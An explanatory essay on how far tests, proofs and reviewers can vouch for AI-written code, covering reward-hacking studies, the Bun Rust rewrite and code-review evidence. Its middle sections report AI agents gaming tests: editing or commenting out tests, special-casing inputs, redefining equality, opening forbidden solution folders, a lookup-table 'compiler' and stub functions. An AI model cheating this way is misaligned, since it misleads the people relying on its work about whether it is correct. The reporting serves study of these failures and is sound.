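A QA agent could simulate 30,000 shop orders overnight, but the bound would apply only to the customers the agent invented. If none of them returned anything, the 30,000 clean runs would provide no evidence about refunds. Failures in real orders can go unnoticed, although Ladkin and Littlewood require that somebody detect every one. For example, a customer who is refunded £2 too much is unlikely to report the error.

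### Finding out what the right answer is

A test needs an oracle, a source of the right answer, to detect a failure. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues sorted 694 publications by where the answers come from. Testers can take them from a formal specification or derive them from something else, such as an older version of the program. Some failures, such as crashes, are obvious without an answer to compare against. In the remaining cases, a person has to judge whether the output is right. Barr and colleagues note that practitioners write test plans but seldom write specifications, yet only 56 of the publications dealt with what to do when there is no automatic oracle.

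Agents have made tests very easy to write, but an agent that misunderstood the request will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding. For example, if it wrongly values a returned item at its £20 list price, its test will check for £20. Testers have several methods that require less knowledge of the right answer, but each misses some errors.

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs to look for one that breaks it. When it finds one, it simplifies the input until it has about the simplest case that still fails. A good rule for the shop is that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The tool might begin with an order of nine items and work down to a single £50 item that the customer bought for £45 and returned for £50. That exposes the refund error without anyone having anticipated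 it. But if an agent responds by capping total refunds at the amount paid, the rule will hold even though a customer who returns one of three £20 items still gets £20 instead of £18.

Fuzzing needs even less knowledge. A fuzzer feeds the program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and watches for a crash or a hang. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and change it further to get deeper into the program. This is a good way to find security holes, but it won't find a wrong refund, because the program pays out £20 without crashing.

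Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the program, such as changing `>=` to `>`, and runs the test suite. If a test fails, the suite can detect that error. The shop's £50 test catches that change, but if the tool lowers the threshold to £49.50, the tests at £49 and £50 both still pass, which reveals a gap between them. *OASIs*, by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, combines this method with generated tests that look for the opposite fault, a check that rejects correct behaviour, and leaves a person to make the improvements. Mutation testing can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. The shop's refund tests might catch every error a tool could insert even if none of them covers discounted goods.

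When an older version of a program exists, a tester can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference. This works best when the new program should behave exactly like the old one, as when agents moved Bun, which already had a test suite, to another programming language. The comparison can't find errors that both versions share. If an agent rewrote the shop's refund code, the old and new versions would give the same wrong refund of £20. The comparison also helps less with new features, where the results should differ and someone has to decide whether they differ in the right way.

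### Proof and the wrong specification

A mathematical proof covers every input, so nobody has to count passing test runs. In formal verification, a person or an agent states in mathematics what the program must do, then writes a proof that the code does it, and a proof checker checks each step. For the sorting function, the statement would be that the developer's two conditions hold for all lists.

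Writing the proof used to be the expensive part of verifying software. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, noted that people had verified complete operating-system kernels, but full verification was often too expensive. AI is now very good at writing proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s about the limits of efficient computation. Both came with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Systems that can do this can very probably prove a lot about ordinary programs. This evidence is indirect, though, because a business program has many more definitions than a theorem and its owners keep changing them.

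Deciding what to prove is a different problem. Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what VP ≠ VNP means, but the shop's manager has never decided what a returned item is worth. An agent could write a correct program and a valid proof for a refund of £20, £18 or £14, depending on the rule in the specification. Even the program that returns an empty list has a valid proof if the specification requires only that the output be in order. An agent that writes both the specification and the code could choose a specification that is easy to satisfy, so somebody else has to check the specification.

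Someone who reads a program's specification instead of its code may have much less to read. Two conditions are enough to specify any sorting program, however long its code: the output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the items in the input. But pricing rules consist mostly of special cases, and a complete specification would have to list them all, so it could easily be as long as the program.

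A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it. A proof about flight software, for example, assumes that the sensors and the computer behave as described, and only tests on the real aircraft can show whether they do. Brucker asks readers which aircraft they would rather board, to challenge the idea that proof is the ideal and testing only a poor substitute.

### Agents that pass the tests by cheating

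The methods described so far assume that whoever writes the code is trying to make it work. An agent may only be trying to pass the tests. A reader commenting on Jain's forecast at Latent Space disputed its claim that an agent can't negotiate with a failing test, quoting Claude as saying "I'll just comment out this broken test". Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

Cheating on tests is hard to measure because a program that passes by cheating looks much like one that passes honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written request. In one problem, the right answer was 2 but the altered test expected 3. They told the agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

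GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench whose tests contained one wrong expected answer, but only 2.9% of similar tasks based on shorter, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often a function had run so that it could give different outputs for the same input. Some redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

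How often the models cheated depended heavily on their instructions. On one set of the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, though OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict ones. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even under strict instructions, but 9% when it could end the task by flagging a problem for a human. That option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

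Wrong tests also occur in real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to define every acceptable solution. An honest agent can therefore write good code and still fail such a test.

Newer models still cheat, but how often depends heavily on the situation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two existing benchmarks. Each model cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie.

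Roth and colleagues also built their own measure. They took 89 programming tasks and left the solution and the final tests in a folder the agent could open, as if somebody had leaked them by accident. Software recorded every time an agent opened the files.

| Instruction to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol opened them | Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | 15.9% | 59.8% |
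| Don't read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The top row probably overstates the cheating. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they print only describes the folder's contents. Without an instruction, an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to look. Claude Opus 5 looked on one task, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to start again without the file. The behavior in the bottom row is harder to excuse, as is the reasoning of another model, GLM-5.2, which decided that it could run the forbidden files as long as it didn't read them.

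### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many companies now have several agents working on the same code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Its 17 experiments ran 20,111 agents in total on ImpossibleBench problems, and the instructions always forbade cheating. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

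Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of what their teammates had submitted, and Vaid told them that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to the sentence about acceptance. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. A company that stops reading code and merges whatever passes its tests is adopting the same rule, and its agents may well have access to that information.

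When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all the others as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there still cheated. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop this.

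Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record showed one agent cheating and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents may copy a cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. They may also have learned from the record how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Both probably contributed, since cheats spread even when marked as rejected, but the same cheat spread more when it was accepted.

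These rates are far too high to apply to ordinary programming, because every problem contained a test that code could pass only by cheating, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't assume that one developer's models are always safe.

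Agents also learn a project's conventions from its existing code. If a cheat gets into a program that nobody reads, later agents may treat it as accepted practice.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Code can legitimately pass its tests and still not be good enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this by having four maintainers from three open-source Python projects review AI-written fixes to their programs. Of the 296 fixes they reviewed, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

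METR also mixed in 47 fixes written by people, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore counted 68% as a full score, so a model would get 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes. Even after this adjustment, which raised the models' scores, their maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

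Some of the rejected fixes had bugs, didn't solve the reported problem, or broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests missed these failures, and maintainers found them by reading the code. But maintainers rejected many other fixes for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. If Sanfilippo is right that people should stop reading code, some of those complaints will matter less, though untidy code may be harder for agents to change.

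The models had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a person would, which put them at a disadvantage. But METR also told the maintainers not to expect the fixes to include tests, which made the comparison more lenient. The original human-written fixes were small, about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to large changes.

The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a great deal since. METR found some evidence that maintainer approval was rising about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The proportion of passing fixes that are unacceptable may not be half for current agents. The study still shows that test scores and maintainers' judgements can differ widely,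 so a company needs to compare the two for itself before it relies on the scores alone.

### Hidden tests and separate testers

Supporters of testing can reasonably answer much of this evidence by pointing out that agents can't tailor code to tests they can't see, and that a separate tester has no reason to hide the programmer's mistakes. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

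Hiding the tests stops the cruder forms of cheating, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiments it brought successful cheating close to zero. It also lowered the agents' scores on normal, solvable tasks, presumably because tests contain useful information about what the user wants. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the scores, but the agents could still write code that recognised particular inputs. Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible, since the agents in Roth and colleagues' study often opened leaked ones.

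*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined how well AI agents' results on visible tests predict their results on hidden ones, using 30 large tasks such as writing a database or an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered single features, while the hidden tests combined those features as a real user would, without adding requirements. Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones, and the largest gaps grew with the size of the program.

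The most blatant case was a "compiler" that only looked up answers in a table. The agent had worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and stored it there. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the system managing the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests.

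Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", though they found deliberate cheating to be rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the software, which fails either way, but cheating and poor design need different remedies. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps with stronger models, and developers have since replaced the models in their study, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, with stronger ones.

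Showing the agent harder tests did not consistently narrow the gap when Zhao and colleagues tried it. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but that task had only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three of them. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

Hidden tests can also have the same gaps as visible ones. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed all of a demanding suite of more than 900 programs used to check professional compilers. It also handled over 97% of the valid programs in the hidden tests that combined features. But it accepted many invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Somebody had to think of testing invalid programs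 to find this problem, because the professional suite contains only valid ones and would have missed it even if it had been kept secret from the agent.

Separate testers help with this if they think of different things. In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined a similar hope, that several teams could write the same program separately and the versions could outvote any one team's mistake. They found no good reason to assume that separately written programs fail independently, and the same doubt applies to an agent that tests another agent's work. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of 100, and the tester misses one of these mistakes in 100. If their errors are independent, one change in 10,000 gets through with a serious mistake. But if a tenth of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the tester shares, about one in 900 does, and making the tester more careful in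 other respects will hardly reduce that rate.

An AI tester can at least catch many agents that cheat. Vaid's reviewer stopped all but one of the cheats. In Zhong and colleagues' older experiments, AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. The size and complexity of the code therefore probably affect how much cheating a monitor catches.

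The shop's refund error involves no cheating. A tester who worked only from the manager's request for 10% off might never try a return, and keeping the tests secret wouldn't change that. A tester who knew how shops work probably would try a return, but would still have to ask the manager for the right refund amount before writing the test.

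## Large programs released without a full human reading

The best-documented attempt to rely on tests and AI reviewers instead of a full human reading is the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it.

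Most of what is known about the rewrite comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and ran the project. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had a strong interest in the rewrite succeeding. But Bun's code is public, so outsiders could check parts of his account.

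Sumner wanted to get rid of memory errors. A running program borrows memory from the computer and returns it, and in Zig the programmer has to arrange each return. If the program never returns some memory, it slowly uses up the computer's supply, and if it returns the same memory twice or uses it after returning it, it can crash. Bun was especially prone to these errors because it mixes Zig with JavaScript, which returns memory automatically. Rust's compiler rejects most code that returns memory twice or uses it after returning it. Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, so he would never have done it.

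Sumner didn't expect the agents to manage it either. When people noticed his experiment in early May, he called their reaction overblown and wrote, "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." He merged the code on 14 May. Some commenters on Hacker News accused him of dishonesty. He replied that when he wrote the message, the code had over 16,000 compiler errors and couldn't print its version number.

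### How the agents translated Bun

The work went through five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents worked out when the program should return each piece of memory. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read them too.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 Zig files as a trial.
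3. About 64 copies of Claude then translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections.
4. None of the result worked at first. The compiler's list of about 16,000 errors became a queue of jobs for the agents.
5. Agents got the program to start, then to run simple commands, and finally to pass Bun's whole test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor.

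The reviewers saw each change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked reasonable but asked another library to close a connection and then freed memory that the library was still using.

When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the agents' instructions rather than the code. Two minutes into the full run, agents started undoing one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he told them to make everything compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying other workarounds. This was a form of reward hacking. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and a few hours later the problem stopped.

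| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Zig code before the rewrite | 535,496 lines, not counting comments |
| Lines added by the merge | 1,009,272 |
| Saved changes (commits) | 6,778 |
| Checks in the test suite | About 1.39 million on Linux, 1.01 million on Windows |
| Tests skipped or deleted | None |
| Computing at Anthropic's list prices | About $165,000 |

The $165,000 covers only the computing before the merge. It leaves out Sumner's time and everything the team and its agents did before the stable release. A commenter in a later Hacker News discussion guessed the true cost was in the millions, but gave no calculation.

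### What Sumner read

A team would have needed nearly seven years to inspect the million new lines at 600 lines a day, the fastest rate Fagan considered acceptable. Sumner read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original, but doesn't say how much. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the porting guide, and that the tests were really running. He tried some commands himself.

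Critics have described the code as unreviewed. Liu (2026), in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, points out that the pull request's only recorded approvals came from two bots, and that the one human reviewer listed hadn't yet responded. That record is compatible with Sumner's account, since he was checking his own project rather than acting as its formal reviewer. But it does mean that nobody independent of the rewrite had approved it. Liu's claim that no person had read all of the code is well supported.

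### A line that looked right

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions from the rewrite and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One of them, in simplified form, was:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected_position)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected_position)
```

The line adds a file to a record that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer is editing it, and checks that the file ended up in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program runs the code inside the brackets before calling the function, and the file is added every time. Rust's `debug_assert!` is for checks that programmers want only during development. When they build the version for users, the compiler removes the check and everything inside the brackets, including the instruction to add the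 file.

The development version of Bun worked, but in the version for users, some web projects showed an error when a developer changed a file. The translated code matched the original almost word for word and had passed the compiler, two AI reviewers and the test suite.

A person comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed the bug too, although an experienced Rust programmer might have recognized it. Testing that feature in the release build would have caught it even if nobody knew about `debug_assert!`.

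A second regression would have been much easier to find by reading. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory. An agent had set the block size to 64 and commented that this was a placeholder until a later phase, but the placeholder remained in the code. It cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. Reaching the lower limit also exposed a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

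Sumner also reported that the new version fixed 128 bugs that people could still reproduce in the last Zig release. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 6.7 GB of memory in the old version and 0.6 GB in the new one. The 128 fixed bugs are hard to compare with the 19 regressions. The fixed bugs had built up over years, and the count probably includes fixes made after the translation, while people had found the regressions in only eight weeks, before a stable release.

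### Use and release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. It started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and confirmed that it contained the new Bun. Running on millions of machines was a demanding trial, but it tested Bun in only one application, which uses only some of its features.

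The stable release came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, and Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists several later promises that also slipped. Some of those 14 weeks went on work other than repairing the translation. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), describe many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3.

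Fixes have continued since August. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports 166 in October, but that total doesn't show how many of the faults came from the translation and how many from older code or new features. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), a Japanese developer's record of upgrading two programs, lists four things that broke. For example, Bun had become stricter about the format of its settings file and no longer accepted an old name for one function. The developer could fix all four without changing how the programs worked.

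At the end of October, Allam (2026) announced in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, now offered an environment running entirely on Bun 1.4.4. That version includes fixes from Bun's October security advisories. Allam mentions two, a newer decompression tool and the removal of a compromised certificate, and neither sounds like a fix for a translation error. None of these accounts attributes a fault to the rewrite, though users often can't tell where a fault came from.

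### The case against the rewrite

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust Bun's test suite to check a million new lines of code when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley is not a neutral critic, since Zig's relationship with Bun had already broken down. But he admits that he hadn't thought AI could do the translation.

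His question is a good one, but Sumner needed the suite to show only that the new version behaved like the old one. He relied on Rust's compiler to catch many of the memory errors the tests had missed. The 19 regressions show that the suite wasn't enough even for this easier task. Sumner seems to have expected this, because he merged the code before he was confident enough to release it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite as serious engineering, citing the guide, the trial and the repeated reviews.

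Kelley also objects that some of the improvements had little to do with Rust. The team made Bun's file smaller partly through work it could have done in Zig, and he says Zig already supported the technique Sumner credits for the extra speed. If he is right, the rewrite still shows that agents can translate a large program, but it is weaker evidence that the translation was worth doing.

Rust's protection has gaps as well. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" when the compiler can't check it, and in July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside such blocks. A commenter on Hacker News said that people who examined the code had found many faults involving unsafe Rust. The commenter said that anybody with basic knowledge of unsafe Rust could see that one function was wrong, yet it stayed in the program for more than a month until an apparently unrelated clean-up removed it. Both the AI reviewers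 and the people failed to catch it, although the commenter doesn't report that it ever caused a crash.

Liu worries most about later repairs. Liu argues that agents translate one function at a time and can break rules that span many functions and exist only in the original author's head. The damage might not appear until an odd crash six months later, when the engineer on call would face a system that nobody had ever understood. By mid-November, six months had passed and none of the later users described here had reported such a crash, but Liu gave six months as an example rather than a deadline.

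Sumner replies that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust. The agents kept the same architecture and most of the same names, so the team's knowledge of the design carried over. This is a strong reply for the code as it stood in May, but it will get weaker as the code changes, because Sumner plans to make it look less like Zig and people are doing less of the work. Piirainen counted 15,800 changes from Bun's own bot in the month before the release, compared with 790 from Sumner. He also quotes Sumner saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". If the team loses its understanding of Bun, these later changes are a more likely cause than the translation.

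### Why a translation is a favourable case

The old program already defined what the new one had to do, so the agents never had to find out what users wanted. Reviewers could settle any doubt about a line by checking the Zig file. Bun's tests checked most of the required behaviour, and they were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, rather than in Zig. Willison (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the tests could therefore be used on a version of Bun written in any language.

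According to The Pragmatic Engineer, repeating the feat also requires a motivated engineer who knows the program very well and a willingness to spend a lot on computing without knowing whether it will work. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, starting in 2021 by translating another program line by line. He could therefore tell when the agents' approach was going wrong without reading everything they wrote.

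Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks the objection that Bun had an oracle (tests to check the result against) understates what happened. He believes anyone who can build a way to verify the result and give proper direction can get AI to write a very complex program. A commenter on Hacker News replied that building the verification is programming, and that Bun's tests took years of it. Both are right, and they disagree about how many projects could produce such tests.

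### Projects with less to copy

Four other projects from 2025 and 2026 had less guidance from an existing program, or gave people less to do with the code.

| Project | Source of right answers | Who understood the design | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's "software factory" | Written scenarios, and imitations of other companies' services | A small team that wrote specifications | Agents found trivial ways to pass narrow tests |
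| OpenAI's internal product | Running the product, users' feedback and automatic rules about structure | The engineers who set those rules | Poor patterns spread through the code |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Existing test suites and an established compiler, GCC | Partly the researcher who set up the tests | New features broke old ones; slow output; invalid programs accepted |
| DwarfStar | Other people's programs for running the same models | Sanfilippo | He gives no count of failures |

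StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's servers and databases, so its mistakes could be expensive. In February 2026 it described a three-person team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. The team found that an agent could pass a narrow test with code that just returned "true". So it wrote scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, and often kept them outside the code, where the coding agents wouldn't see them. An AI judged how many runs of these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

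The team also had agents build working imitations of the services its product connects to, such as Slack and Okta. It could then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including dangerous failures, without touching the real services. The real services provide a standard for correct behavior, but only for the product's connections to them. For everything else, StrongDM relied on its scenarios and an AI's judgment of what would satisfy a user. It published no failure rates, so its account shows that a team can work under these rules but not how safe the resulting software is.

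OpenAI's project began with an empty folder in August 2025. Five months later it had about a million lines of code, none written by hand, and hundreds of people inside the company were using the product. People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Engineers concentrated on design documents and on automatic checks that rejected code placed in the wrong part of the structure. Agents could open the product in a browser, reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the result.

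The agents copied existing patterns in the code, including bad ones. The team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up until it wrote down its principles and had agents do the cleanup regularly. People had noticed the problem, so somebody was still looking at the code or at least its effects. OpenAI said it didn't yet know how coherent the design would remain over years. Liu raised the same question about Bun.

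The C compiler was an experiment, and Anthropic published it without recommending it for real use. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on it for about two weeks, for just under $20,000. They got stuck compiling Linux, because it is one enormous program and every copy kept running into the same bug. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux's files and left a random selection to Claude's compiler. If Linux failed to work, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, and different copies could work on different bugs.

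This is a clever use of an older program, but few new products have an equivalent program to use. The compiler eventually built a working Linux, though it still needed GCC for one part of the startup code on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Towards the end, fixes and new features kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini himself worried that programmers would release software they had never personally verified.

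DwarfStar is most like Bun because both projects had existing programs to compare against and a person who knew the design. But Sanfilippo couldn't assume the other programs were right. Sumner treated Bun's Zig version as correct unless he had a reason not to, which is how the old counting error ended up in the new code.

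## What human and AI reviewers catch

Two AI reviewers checked each file of Bun's new code, and at least 19 regressions still got through. Nobody knows whether human reviewers would have done better. Researchers need code with known faults to measure how much a reviewer misses, and many of the most quoted figures on code review come from studies that didn't use such code.

### What people catch

Monperrus supports his case against human review partly with a short Microsoft paper whose title claims more than its evidence supports. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects, this figure doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers find. Bacchelli and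 Bird's 14% has the same weakness. If reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify real defects, the figure is 15% whether the code had 15 defects and they found them all, or it had 150 and they found a tenth.

The paper is more informative about when people review well. Programmers found only 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. The useful share was noticeably lower for changes to 20 or more files. Czerwonka and colleagues measured the programmers' opinions, so these figures don't give a detection rate either.

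### How closely people check AI-written code

In Sonar's survey of developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing. Some of the others may check it most of the time, and a colleague may still review it later. Effort, as well as carelessness, may explain skipped checks, since 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

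Public records seem to show even less checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61%, and a person had reviewed only 16%. But many of those projects may review few pull requests of any kind. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person had reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's.

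GitHub's records also don't show whether a developer read the code before opening the pull request. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

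Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review of agents' work had become more common. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the level for people's code. Faros AI, by contrast, found that unreviewed merges rose as teams used more AI, but its figures cover all pull requests at its customers rather than agents' work on public projects.

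*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The code changes did not get smaller, and the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reviewers approved agents' code out of habit. But the study had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during 2025, so the extra approvals may have been sensible.

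Other evidence suggests that people still put work into these reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

### Anthropic's figures for its AI reviewer

Anthropic runs a team of AI agents on nearly every pull request. They look for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still has to approve the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

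The figure that rose to 54% is the share of pull requests that received substantive comments, not the share of bugs caught. Anthropic doesn't define "substantive", and the other 46% may have been sound or may have contained bugs that nobody noticed. Output per engineer had also tripled in a year, so the code under review was probably changing as well as the reviewer.

The figure of less than 1% covers only problems that the AI reported. A reviewer that found one real bug and missed 99 others would have a perfect score. Engineers may also ignore a doubtful finding without marking it as wrong. In Anthropic's breakdown by size, changes of more than 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, which is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines, while changes of under 50 lines averaged 0.5, which is more than 10 per 1,000. The AI may miss more bugs in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code.

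Only Anthropic's retrospective test deals directly with missed bugs. The company estimated that its AI reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused incidents on claude.ai if it had checked every change.

Anthropic's engineers had already missed all of those bugs, so the result shows that AI review can catch bugs that people miss. It doesn't show whether AI or people are better reviewers, because the test left out every bug that people had caught, including any the AI might have missed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the same reviews would have raised.

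### Tests with known bugs

A fairer comparison includes bugs that human reviewers caught as well as ones they missed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a test, CRBugBench, from the history of 98 open-source projects. In 500 of its tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the project merged the change. In the other 500, people found it only after the merge. The researchers gave AI agents each original change without mentioning a bug, and counted a catch if the bug was among an agent's top five findings.

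The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall.

| Share of all 1,000 bugs | Human reviewers caught it | Human reviewers missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 caught it | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 missed it | 10.2% | 17.9% |

People score 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of the two kinds of bug, so 71.9% against 50% doesn't prove that the AI is the better reviewer. The separate results for each kind are more useful. The AI found most of the bugs people had missed, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed about a fifth of the bugs its people caught. The test didn't measure false alarms or include bugs that nobody has found.

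Together, people and the AI caught 82.1%. A real team might do worse, because people may read differently once they have the AI's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time.

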